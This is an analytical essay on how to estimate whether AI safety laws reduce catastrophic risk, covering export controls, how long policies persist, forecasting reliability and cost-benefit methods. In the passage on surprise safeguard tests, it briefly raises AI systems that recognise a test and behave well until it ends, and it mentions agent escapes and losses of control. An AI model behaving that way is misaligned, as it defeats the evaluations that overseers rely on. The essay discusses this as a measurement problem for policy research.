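With so few developers, chance can produce a result of this size. If there are eight large companies with one release each, a policy change at one moves the group's figure by 12.5 points. The products are also global, so European rules affect both groups. A small company may also copy the reports that a large one publishes for California, which would raise the figure in the second row and hide part of the law's effect. Companies also act before a law takes effect. If preparation for the law had already raised the large developers from 50% to 60% in 2025, the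 true effect would be 25 points instead of 15.

A second method, regression discontinuity, compares cases just above and just below a legal threshold. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, and imposes the stricter duties on it, if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Apart from the effect of those duties, a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 operations should behave much like one trained with 0.9 × 10^25. Researchers could send the same dangerous requests to public models just above and just below the threshold, then check whether the share of refusals jumps there. They could do this without any company's cooperation.

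But few models lie that close to the threshold, and outsiders' estimates of training computation can easily be off by more than a model's distance from it. Developers can also stop training just short of the threshold. A cluster of models there would be good evidence of avoidance, but it would spoil the comparison, because the companies that avoid the rule may differ from those that don't. If each company uses the same safeguards for all its models, there will be no jump in safeguards at the threshold, even if the law improved them all. And a jump would show the law's effect only on models near the threshold, whereas the greatest danger probably comes from models far above it.

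### The case of chip export controls

American controls on chip exports offer the most complete record of a rule aimed at advanced AI, and computing power is easier to measure than developers' caution. In October 2022 the United States barred exports to China of advanced AI chips and the tools to make them, and barred Americans from supporting their production there.

The early steps in the chain partly worked. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, responded to the first limits by designing weaker chips for China, and the government tightened the limits in 2023 to cover those too. Le and colleagues note that Nvidia later wrote down $5.5 billion on the H20, another chip for the Chinese market. A loss of that size suggests that the controls were preventing real sales.

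To estimate how much the controls have reduced China's computing power, an analyst has to compare what China has with what it would have had without them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China's largest AI data centre has 10% of the computing capacity of the largest American one. The controls account for 10 points of the 90-point gap if a Chinese company would otherwise have built a site with 20% of the American capacity, and for 40 points if it would have built one with 50%.

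Several other causes could explain part of such a gap. Nvidia was ahead of Chinese chip designers before 2022, American companies may have more money to spend on a single site, and the Chinese government has its own reasons to favour domestic chips. A shortage of Chinese-made chips would be only partly a separate cause, because the controls also deny Chinese factories the best tools. One site is also a rough measure of a country's computing power, since Chinese developers can spread their work over several sites, rent chips abroad or use smuggled ones.

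Difference-in-differences would help little here, because no country not subject to the controls was similar enough to China in 2022. Comparing China's growth before and after the rule is also unreliable, because companies that expect a ban buy chips early. The controls may also become less effective over time if they lead China to build a chip industry that it would otherwise have built later or not at all.

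Le and colleagues used language models to simulate 13 of the parties involved, including both governments, chipmakers and AI companies. The simulated parties formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both American and Chinese parties, and they planned two rival chip industries. When the researchers instructed each party to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions had members from both countries. Because the instructions changed the outcome so much, the simulation can suggest reactions to look for, but it is not evidence of what the controls did.

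Even a good estimate of the effect on computing power would leave the effect on risk uncertain. Fewer chips probably delay the most capable Chinese models, which lowers the risk if developers elsewhere use the delay to make their systems safer. The delay does little to prevent misuse of models that run on modest hardware. A developer short of chips may also cut back on safety tests first. An American lead doesn't guarantee more careful developers either. The Future of Life Institute's safety index gives failing grades to DeepSeek in China, xAI in the United States and Mistral in Europe.

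### How long laws last

A law's long-term effect depends on whether it survives and on whether it would have passed later anyway. Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023) reports that the economist Zach Freitas-Groff measured both for more than 800 American state policies that went to close referendums after 1900. He used a threshold design, which compares proposals that narrowly passed with ones that narrowly failed. A proposal that wins 50.5% of the vote is probably much like one that wins 49.5%, so large differences in what happens to them later are likely due to the result itself.

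Passing a referendum raised the chance that a policy was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by over 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80% of the policies that had narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that had narrowly failed. Many of the failed policies that eventually passed did so within the first few years or decades.

*AI & Policy 1/3* acknowledges the objection that governments would adopt best practice anyway. For these referendums, that was true a little under 40% of the time. Supporters of a defeated measure do try again. In *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023) found that towns where a land-conservation referendum barely fails later hold about 0.5 more such referendums than towns where one barely passes.

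These figures make a large difference over a long horizon. In the earlier invented example, a rule that halved a yearly risk of 1% lowered the risk over 75 years by 21.5 percentage points if it lasted. Suppose such a rule has an 80% chance of being in force throughout if it passes now, and a 40% chance if it is rejected. Passing it then lowers the risk by 0.4 × 21.5, or 8.6 points. An analyst who assumed that the rule would last once passed, and that rejection would only delay it by five years, would estimate a reduction of only 1.7 points.

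AI laws may persist less than these policies did. Freitas-Groff thinks policies persist because people lose interest after the vote, so neither side pursues a reversal. He finds that policies that keep attracting attention persist less, and interest in AI safety has grown. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. In November 2026, his administration recommended mandatory independent testing and the power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

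The legislature may not adopt these recommendations. If it does, the veto will have delayed such rules by only a few years. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. Those two years could account for most of the law's total benefit if the decisive transition to more powerful AI comes in 2027, though they would make little difference over a century.

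A law can also become weaker without being repealed. The EU has kept the AI Act but postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. A threshold of 10^26 operations will miss a growing number of dangerous models if developers learn to get the same abilities from less computation. An analyst therefore has to estimate how long a law will keep covering the danger, which may be much less time than the law lasts.

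### When the measure improves and the risk does not

Compliance, incidents and computing power are intermediate outcomes, and any of them can improve without making a catastrophe less likely. In medicine, for example, doctors in the 1980s gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because survivors with more irregular beats were more likely to die suddenly. A large randomised study, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, then found that patients on two of the drugs died more often than those on a placebo, even though the drugs suppressed the irregular beats.

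For AI laws, one way this can happen is that another necessary link is missing. Le and colleagues score how well a measure blocks a given kind of failure with the product

C = r × a × v × e × t × h

where r is the measure's relevance, a its coverage of the people who matter, v verification, e enforcement, t timeliness and h the ability to contain or recall the technology. Suppose a law triples verification from 0.3 to 0.9 while enforcement stays at zero. The score is still zero, because inspectors who find a dangerous system cannot do anything about it. Le and colleagues say that the score is not a probability model, and use it only to find the weakest factor.

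California's incident reports are an example of improving one factor at a time. Newsom's order of September 2026 sought ways to make the reports cover more losses of control, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Broader reports could lower the risk if companies took more care to avoid reportable incidents, or if customers and investors reacted to the reports. To stop a dangerous model directly, officials would also need something like the proposed shutdown power and enough time to use it.

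An intermediate outcome can also improve because the activity has moved out of view or because developers have learned to do well on the measure itself. The number of published safety frameworks is especially weak evidence because a company can write one without changing how it trains or tests a model. The share of attacks that succeed when outsiders test a company's safeguards unannounced is harder to lower without improving them.

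Researchers could check whether surprise tests of developers' safeguards predict lesser harms. If developers whose safeguards do better in these tests later have fewer escapes and intrusions, after adjusting for the number and capability of the agents they run, the tests deserve more weight in estimates of a law's effect. These data would not show whether the tests also predict the rare failures that could kill millions, which may come from systems that can recognise a test and behave well until it is over.

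## Whether the estimates can be trusted

Records of existing laws can't show how much safer behaviour lowers the chance of a catastrophe, so every estimate of a policy's effect relies on someone's judgement for that step. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should not rely on such judgements. They discuss the probability that AI causes human extinction, but most of their argument also applies to lesser catastrophes and to estimates of how much a law would change the risk.

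### No past cases and no tested theory

Narayanan and Kapoor start from a principle of liberal government, that a state which restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they couldn't reasonably reject. Anyone who bases a restriction on a probability therefore has to justify that probability. They recognise three possible justifications: past cases, a reliable theory, or the judgement of a forecaster with a good record.

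Insurers estimate a driver's accident risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different group might change the estimate by perhaps 20%. People have proposed estimating the risk of extinction from AI by comparing it with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these how likely anyone is to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

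The law professor Tokson (2024) answers in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* that the parts of the scenario do have precedents. Programs already beat people at chess and Go. An AI system trained to quickly sort data learned to delete it all. Invasive animals have wiped out native species. A forecaster can use such cases to estimate the probability of each part, then multiply the probabilities.

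Tokson's examples show that each part is possible. To turn them into probabilities, a forecaster would also need the cases in which nothing went wrong, such as animals that arrived in a new habitat and wiped out no other species, and Tokson doesn't count those. The objection therefore still holds for the total risk, but it is weaker for some of the links between a policy and the risk. For example, officials could send disguised test orders to companies that sell synthetic DNA and count how many the companies stop.

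A reliable theory makes it possible to estimate the risk from asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. They can use physics, with some data from nuclear tests, to calculate how large an impact would darken the skies long enough to ruin agriculture. AI risk depends on technology and politics, and nobody has equations like those of physics for either.

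*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, also says that no one can check a model of AI catastrophe against outcomes. It suggests running several models and averaging the results, as weather forecasters do. But weather forecasters give more weight to models that have predicted well, and models of catastrophe have no track record. A more promising suggestion is to test parts of a model. If a model assumes that AI makes novice hackers twice as likely to succeed, researchers can test that assumption in a randomised trial.

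### Disagreement among forecasters

The remaining basis for an estimate is judgement. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters said 0.12% or less. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

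A later project by the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%.

The estimates vary so widely that many of these people must be badly wrong, but the range doesn't show which ones. A government that ignores all the numbers and declines to act is still treating the risk as small enough to accept. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that whoever wants to restrict freedom bears the burden of proof, but they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader commenting on their essay points out that the same uncertainty should undermine that claim.

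### Measuring skill at rare events

A forecaster who can't explain an estimate might still earn trust by being right about other things. Evaluators often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% for something that happens scores 0.3², or 0.09. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, explains that the log score penalizes errors near 0% and 100% much more heavily than the Brier score does.

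Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither the log score nor the Brier score can reveal skill at judging rare events. They imagine two forecasters who answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%. One always gives the true probability, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. An evaluator would need about 100 million forecasts from each to be 95% sure that the first would get the better log score, and about a trillion for the Brier score. A forecaster could therefore have an excellent record and still put a one-in-a-million risk at 1%.

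These numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. MacKay warns that scores from different sets of events cannot be compared fairly. If both forecasters answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, and about 100,000 questions would be enough under the log score, or about 1,000 if every question were about an event that rare.

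So evaluators can measure forecasters' skill at rare events when many such events occur, as with the failures of individual machines. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) supports a narrower version of the objection. It shows that scoring rules alone cannot assess forecasts of extreme events, and it proposes other checks, but those also need data on extremes. Even a forecaster who had done well on 1,000 rare events of other kinds might be wrong about AI.

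Narayanan and Kapoor also think the log score encourages inflated estimates, because a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty. But a forecaster who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 5% gets the best log score, on average, by reporting the mean, about 2.6%. Although that may look high, it is also the right probability to use in a decision.

### From unreliable numbers to policy

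Even if all these premises are true, it doesn't follow that governments should ignore the danger. Tokson argues that if governments couldn't restrict freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, a huge share of existing law would be invalid. Governments already regulate in response to climate change, pandemics and genetic modification, although they can't calculate those risks precisely. He accepts that the uncertainty about AI is greater.

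This is a good reply to anyone who wants to wait for a precise number, but it doesn't make the available numbers more accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor still favour policies that help across a wide range of risk estimates, including a negligible one, and accept that less burdensome measures need less justification. Their objection is strongest against a burdensome policy that is worthwhile at a risk of 10% but not at 0.1%.

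### The future that nobody sees

Waiting for the outcome would do little to separate the 10% and 8% in the first invented example, and estimates that are further apart are not much easier to test. Suppose one analyst puts the risk of catastrophe over the next decade at 10% and another puts it at 5%, and an observer thinks they are equally likely to be right. If the decade passes without a catastrophe, the observer's confidence in the 5% estimate rises from 50% to only

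0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) = 51.4%.

If a catastrophe happens, her confidence in the 10% estimate rises to

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.05) = 66.7%,

which still leaves a one-in-three chance that the lower estimate was right. If the risk stayed the same every decade, she would need 55 decades without a catastrophe to become 95% confident in the 5% estimate.

Estimates of a policy's effect are even harder to check, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the decision had gone the other way. Suppose a law passes and two analysts both put the risk of catastrophe with the law at 5%. One thinks the risk would have been 10% without it, and the other thinks the law has no effect. Since they agree on the risk with the law, whether a catastrophe happens is no evidence for one analyst over the other.

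Two analysts who disagree about how much a law changes the probability of catastrophe may also disagree about something observable. If one thinks the law works by making companies test their models twice as much, researchers can look for that increase by comparing those companies with ones the law doesn't cover. Analysts could therefore publish, alongside their estimate of a law's effect, the intermediate outcomes they expect with and without it, such as the amount of testing.

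Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay doubts that the future without a policy can be defined. An estimate of asteroid risk can leave out human efforts to deflect the asteroid. The reader argues that AI risk has no such baseline, because companies make their systems controllable as an ordinary part of building a useful product. This is a serious problem for estimates of the risk from AI with no safety work, but not for estimates of a policy's effect, because their baseline includes those ordinary precautions. Analysts still have to forecast what those precautions will be.

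### Forecasts that met results

Forecasters have made many predictions about AI that researchers can check. Most of the Forecasting Research Institute's biorisk panel expected AI to match top virologists on the troubleshooting test only after 2030, but o3 had done so by April 2025. That mistake doesn't show that the panel misjudged how dangerous such a model would be.

The 2022 tournament had similar surprises. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025. Across that result and three other AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Four surprises in the same direction suggest that both groups underestimated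 AI progress, although one alone could have been bad luck. They did not underestimate technology in general, since they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper by 2024 than it did.

People have done better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines predictions that 421 people made for the end of 2025. Their median forecast of the best AI score on a very hard mathematics test was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. They were also almost exactly right about a test of AI research skills. They did worse on AI's effects outside such tests. They forecast that three leading AI companies would have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was about $30 billion. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk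 to "high", which it did.

To estimate a policy's effect, analysts need to know what AI lets people do, and a model's test scores may not show this. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that measured it directly. Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI in biology, ran the trial in the summer of 2025. It randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One could use the internet, and the other could also use leading AI models with their safety filters off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was the share who completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless type of virus.

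Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 77 forecasters predicted the results before they came out.

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

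The median forecast of 27% implies that about 21 of the 77 people with AI would succeed, but only four did. The forecasters clearly overestimated what novices could achieve. It is less clear whether they were wrong about how much AI helps, because so few people succeeded in either group. The trial's 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI runs from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. That range includes the 2.25-fold increase implied by the median forecasts. Hong and colleagues later pooled the data from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.7 to 2.6.

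Superforecasters were the most accurate and virologists the least, but the groups had only 17 to 30 members each and the differences between them were not statistically significant. Experts had done better than superforecasters on the AI benchmarks in the 2022 tournament, so the record doesn't justify automatically preferring either group.

The panel in the biorisk study underestimated how quickly AI would improve on a written virology test, while the forecasters in this study overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory. An estimate of how many attacks a safeguard would prevent depends on both judgements.

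Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters learned the results and answered again. Their median estimate of the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

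Parry and colleagues also asked participants how they would estimate the risk if a later trial found that AI raised the success rate from 5% to 25%. The median estimate of outbreak risk rose to 0.7%. So these forecasters' estimates of catastrophic risk do respond to a measurable result, and in a sensible direction. But the trial can't show whether a fivefold improvement in the laboratory should roughly double the outbreak risk or multiply it by ten. Their estimates also moved closer together in the second survey, but by then they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results, so imitation may explain some of the agreement.

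### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems might eventually do this work better than people. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test that compares how accurately AI systems and people forecast events that haven't happened yet. In June 2026, Abaluck used its data to compare superforecasters with AI models chosen by their results in earlier rounds, so that one lucky round wouldn't make a model look accurate. He concluded that the best models were about as accurate as the median member of the public and still less accurate than superforecasters.

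A month later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported no statistically significant difference in accuracy between superforecasters and the best systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. However, the human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for the humans and AI systems having answered different questions. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

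*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, the company that employs superforecasters commercially, disputes the result because the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams. It also suggests that AI systems may copy the betting-market prices they see. One model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line* that by 11 August none of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark had clearly beaten the market price it received. Those forecasters include the superforecasters' median, so the comparison doesn't show that people improved on the market price more than the AI systems did.

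Comparing AI forecasts with current human forecasts avoids the problem of old data. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared a team of the best AI forecasters with a team of ten professional human forecasters on 99 questions, and hid the professionals' answers from the AI systems. The AI team finished 1.25 points behind, a gap small enough to be due to chance. It had finished 20 points behind in the second quarter of 2025. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

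Such systems could forecast the effects of dozens of versions of a law in an afternoon, which no expert panel could do. But the Metaculus questions were about events at most a few months away, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter.

### From short questions to catastrophes

Good scores on such questions reveal little about accuracy on very small probabilities. Suppose the true risk of a catastrophe is 0.1% and a forecaster says 1%. On average, the tenfold error makes her Brier score worse by

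(0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.00008.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put superforecasters 0.017 Brier points ahead of the best AI systems. That gap is about 200 times the expected penalty for forecasting 1% when the true risk is 0.1%, so a system could close the whole gap while overestimating every rare risk tenfold.

In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions with known answers and their estimates of long-term risks. If the accurate short-term forecasters had agreed about the risk by 2100, that would have been a reason to trust their figure. As it is, choosing the most accurate participants doesn't settle whose estimate of catastrophe to believe, although short-term skill may still carry over to long-term questions.

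Two simple methods, predicting no change and continuing the current trend, also did better than individual participants on those questions. They did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen. A rule that always predicts no catastrophe will be right every time until one happens. The participants' median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's.

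Abaluck proposes testing AI forecasters on events closer to the catastrophe before relying on their forecasts to trigger regulation. For example, they could predict biosecurity failures short of disaster, or how much a new model would speed up the training of other models. Success on those questions would be better evidence of their reliability than success in predicting car deliveries. For policy effects, the closest test would be to predict the results of randomised trials of safeguards, such as how many test orders for dangerous DNA get through with and without a new screening rule.

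### When errors cancel out

Defenders of these estimates can accept that the baseline is unreliable and still trust the comparison between two scenarios. A forecaster who is too worried about AI will probably overestimate the risk both with a law and without it, so the errors might cancel out. Whether they do depends on the kind of error and on how the analyst compares the two figures. In this invented example, a law cuts the true risk from 2% to 1%.

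| | Without the law | With the law | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True risk | 2% | 1% | 1 point | 50% |
| Both estimates five times too high | 10% | 5% | 5 points | 50% |
| Both estimates 4 points too high | 6% | 5% | 1 point | 17% |

If an error multiplies both estimates by the same factor, it cancels out of their ratio but not their difference. For example, a forecaster might overestimate how often people attempt attacks, when the law would stop half of all attempts. If she instead imagines an extra danger that the law doesn't affect, she adds the same amount to both estimates, so the difference is right and the ratio is wrong. Someone who relies on the ratio has to assume that the forecaster's error multiplies the estimates rather than adding to them.

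In the Active Site forecasts, the virologists may have estimated AI's relative effect well despite misjudging the baseline. Their forecast of the success rate without AI was about 4.5 times too high, but their median forecasts with and without AI imply that AI would multiply the rate by 1.33. Hong and colleagues estimate from their pooled analysis that AI multiplied success on the three core tasks by 1.32. The superforecasters were much closer on the success rates, but their medians imply a doubling. The estimate of 1.32 is very uncertain, with a range from 0.69 to 2.35, so the virologists' close match is partly luck. Still, the forecasts show that the group with the most accurate baseline may not have the most accurate ratio.

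Errors that differ between the two estimates make the comparison worse. Suppose each estimate is typically off by 3 percentage points. If the errors have a correlation of r, the typical error in the difference is

3 × √(2 × (1 − r)) points.

A policy's estimated effect is the difference between the estimated probabilities of catastrophe with and without it. If each estimate has a standard error of 3 percentage points, the standard error of the difference is 4.2 points when their errors are uncorrelated, but only 1.3 points when the correlation is 0.9. Surveys can raise the correlation by asking the same person about both scenarios in one sitting, with the same background assumptions.

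Errors don't cancel in either the ratio or the difference when a policy works only in some possible scenarios. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that advanced AI is either hard to control, with a 40% risk of catastrophe, or easy to control, with a 2% risk. Rule A, a testing requirement, halves the risk, but only if control is easy. Rule B, an emergency shutdown power, cuts the risk by a tenth, but only if control is hard.

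| Chance that control is hard | Risk with neither rule | Reduction from rule A | Reduction from rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.8% | 0.9 points (16%) | 0.4 points (7%) |
| 50% | 21% | 0.5 points (2%) | 2.0 points (10%) |

Two analysts who agree about what each rule does in each world could still disagree about its overall effect if they disagree about how likely each world is. A mistake about those probabilities can also change which rule looks better. Rule A prevents more catastrophes if the chance that control is hard is below 20%, and rule B prevents more if it is higher.

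Jackson and colleagues make a more cautious version of the argument. They note that two models can give very different figures for expected damage and still rank the same policies in the same order, which they regard as a good sign. Agreement is a better sign if the models make different assumptions about how hard AI is to control, because the ranking then probably doesn't depend on those assumptions. But if both models assume a 10% chance that control is hard, both will rank rule A first, and both will be wrong if the right figure is 50%.

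To choose between two rules that cost the same, a legislator only needs to know which one reduces the probability of catastrophe more. To decide whether either rule is worth its cost, the legislator needs to know the absolute reduction, and if the baseline probability is five times too high, the estimated reduction will also be five times too high.

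## Choosing a policy when its effect is uncertain

A legislator deciding whether a law is worth its cost has to compare money with a reduction in the probability of catastrophe. Some methods for doing this need an estimate of the law's effect, while others are meant to work without one.

### Putting a price on a lower risk

Cost-benefit analysis converts both costs and benefits into dollars, using the value of a statistical life. Economists derive this value from what people pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their own risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for prices and incomes, currently uses $14.2 million.

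In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the method to nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. They put the risk over the next decade at about 1.85%, based on published estimates, mostly Toby Ord's. They then assume that a package of measures costing the US government less than $400 billion over ten years would lower that risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

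Such a catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of all people, so the package would prevent about 181,500 expected American deaths. At $7 million per death prevented, the low end of the official range in 2021, the benefit is worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley suppose that the government pays immediately and gets the whole benefit ten years later. Discounting at 7% a year reduces this benefit to $646 billion.

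The result depends directly on the assumed 0.1 points. With their other values unchanged, the calculation gives:

| Assumed fall in risk over the decade | Benefit | Benefit per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | $65 billion | $0.16 |
| 0.06 points | about $400 billion | about $1 |
| 0.1 points | $646 billion | $1.60 |
| 0.5 points | $3.2 trillion | $8 |

Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is the better estimate. They argue for the lower figure by imagining a huge number of worlds that fit the present evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them, which they call a low bar. But estimating the policy's effect also requires subtracting any worlds in which the package would cause a catastrophe, and they acknowledge that experts disagree about what the nuclear measures would do.

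The calculation also has little bearing on AI policy in particular, because AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of its roughly $320 billion in costs. Most of the money would go on preventing pandemics, and the paper gives a second argument for that spending which needs no forecast of an unprecedented event. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures would cost. Nobody can yet make the same argument for AI, because there is no record of AI disasters on that scale.

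Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asks what share of its income a country should spend on lowering the risk of extinction from AI. In his model, spending can remove only part of the risk, and each further dollar removes less than the one before:

risk = unavoidable part + avoidable part × (1 − ξ)ⁿ

Here n is the amount spent, measured in years of GDP, and ξ is the fraction of the avoidable risk that one full year's GDP would remove. Jones's baseline is a 1% risk over ten years, half of it avoidable, with ξ at 50%. He gets these results for the best level of spending:

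| Assumption | Share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Only 20% of the risk is avoidable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the avoidable risk | 7.2% |
| The risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random parameter values. The best level of spending was at least 1% of GDP a year in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%, mostly those where the risk was low and spending was ineffective. The 65.1% depends on the ranges Jones chose, so it is not the probability that such spending is worthwhile. For example, he treated every value of ξ from 0 to 99% as equally likely because there are no data to narrow it down.

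The amounts Jones recommends seem too high even on his own assumptions. In his baseline, spending a year's GDP, or about $85,000 per person, lowers the risk of death by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth $25,000 at his value of $10 million per life. Even the first dollars spent return only about 40 cents each. The equations appear to measure spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of life in single years of income, which makes spending look ten times cheaper than it is.

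Spending 1% of GDP a year could still be right. Over ten years it would cost about $8,500 per person, which is worthwhile if it lowers each person's risk of death by at least 0.085 percentage points. Jones's baseline implies a fall of only about 0.03 points, but he may underestimate what the first dollars achieve. In his baseline, $400 billion would lower the risk by about 0.005 points, a twentieth of what Shulman and Thornley assume for the same money. Their package also covers dangers other than AI, which may explain some of the gap, but neither figure is based on measurements of what such spending does.

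*Is artificial intelligence a hazardous technology?* (Herzog, 2024) finds an even sharper dependence on how effective regulation is. In its model, the best amount of protection against existential risk is either none or the maximum possible, depending partly on that effectiveness. This is because each unit of protection removes the same amount of risk, so if the first unit is worth adding, all of them are.

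### The smallest reduction worth paying for

In a break-even analysis, the analyst calculates how large a rule's effect would have to be for its benefits to equal its costs, without assuming what the effect will be, and leaves others to judge whether the rule can achieve that. *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Gibson and Tang, 2025) considers this method as one alternative to standard cost-benefit analysis for AI rules.

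Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule costs $10 billion a year and that the catastrophe it addresses would kill one million people. At $14.2 million per life, the loss would be $14.2 trillion. The break-even reduction is

$10 billion / $14.2 trillion = 0.0007, or 0.07 percentage points a year.

How hard that target is to meet depends on the baseline risk. If the risk without the rule is 1% a year, the rule has to remove 7% of it. If it is 0.1%, the rule has to remove 70%, and if it is below 0.07%, even a rule that eliminated the risk would cost more than it saved.

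The break-even reduction also depends on whose deaths are counted. The example values every life at the American figure, while Shulman and Thornley count only American lives. About 4% of the world's people are American, so if the deaths were spread evenly, 40,000 of the million would be in the United States. Counting only those raises the break-even reduction to about 1.8 points a year.

The break-even reduction of 0.07 points depends only on the rule's cost and the harm from the catastrophe, so it doesn't show whether the rule would achieve that reduction. For that, legislators need an estimate of the rule's effect. For example, forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's biorisk panel implied that three safeguards would reduce the risk by 0.85 points if AI could help non-experts make a virus. For a catastrophe that kills 100,000 people, that reduction is worth about $12 billion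 at $14.2 million per death. Allowing for futures where AI lacks this ability, the reduction is at most about 0.2 points, which is worth less than $3 billion. Safeguards costing $5 billion a year would therefore be worthwhile only under the first estimate.

### When a tiny chance seems to justify anything

The more people a catastrophe would kill, the smaller the break-even reduction becomes. If the loss includes everyone who might ever live, almost any reduction seems worth almost any price. In *Rules for Robots*, Broughel calls this "Pascal's mugging", after a thought experiment by Nick Bostrom in which a stranger persuades the philosopher Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an enormous reward.

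Such reasoning can also support opposite policies. A pause in AI development might have a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction, and a similar chance of causing it by letting a more reckless country take the lead. Broughel points out that prevention can raise existential risk. Winter and Bullock add that advanced AI might avert a nuclear war or a pandemic, and doubt that its risks are "more infinite" than its benefits. With stakes this large, the choice of policy depends on which of two tiny probabilities is larger, and nobody can tell which one is.

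One solution is to give the loss a finite value. At $14.2 million per life, the lives of all 330 million Americans are worth about $4.7 quadrillion, so lowering the risk of losing them all by one in a billion is worth only $4.7 million. Shulman and Thornley defend this limit on democratic grounds. Cost-benefit analysis reflects what citizens are willing to pay for their own safety, whereas a policy based on the value of all future people could require sacrifices that voters would reject. People who care most about future generations may think this leaves out the main reason to act, but Shulman and Thornley argue that spending up to the cost-benefit limit would reduce existential risk by almost as much as the more demanding policy.

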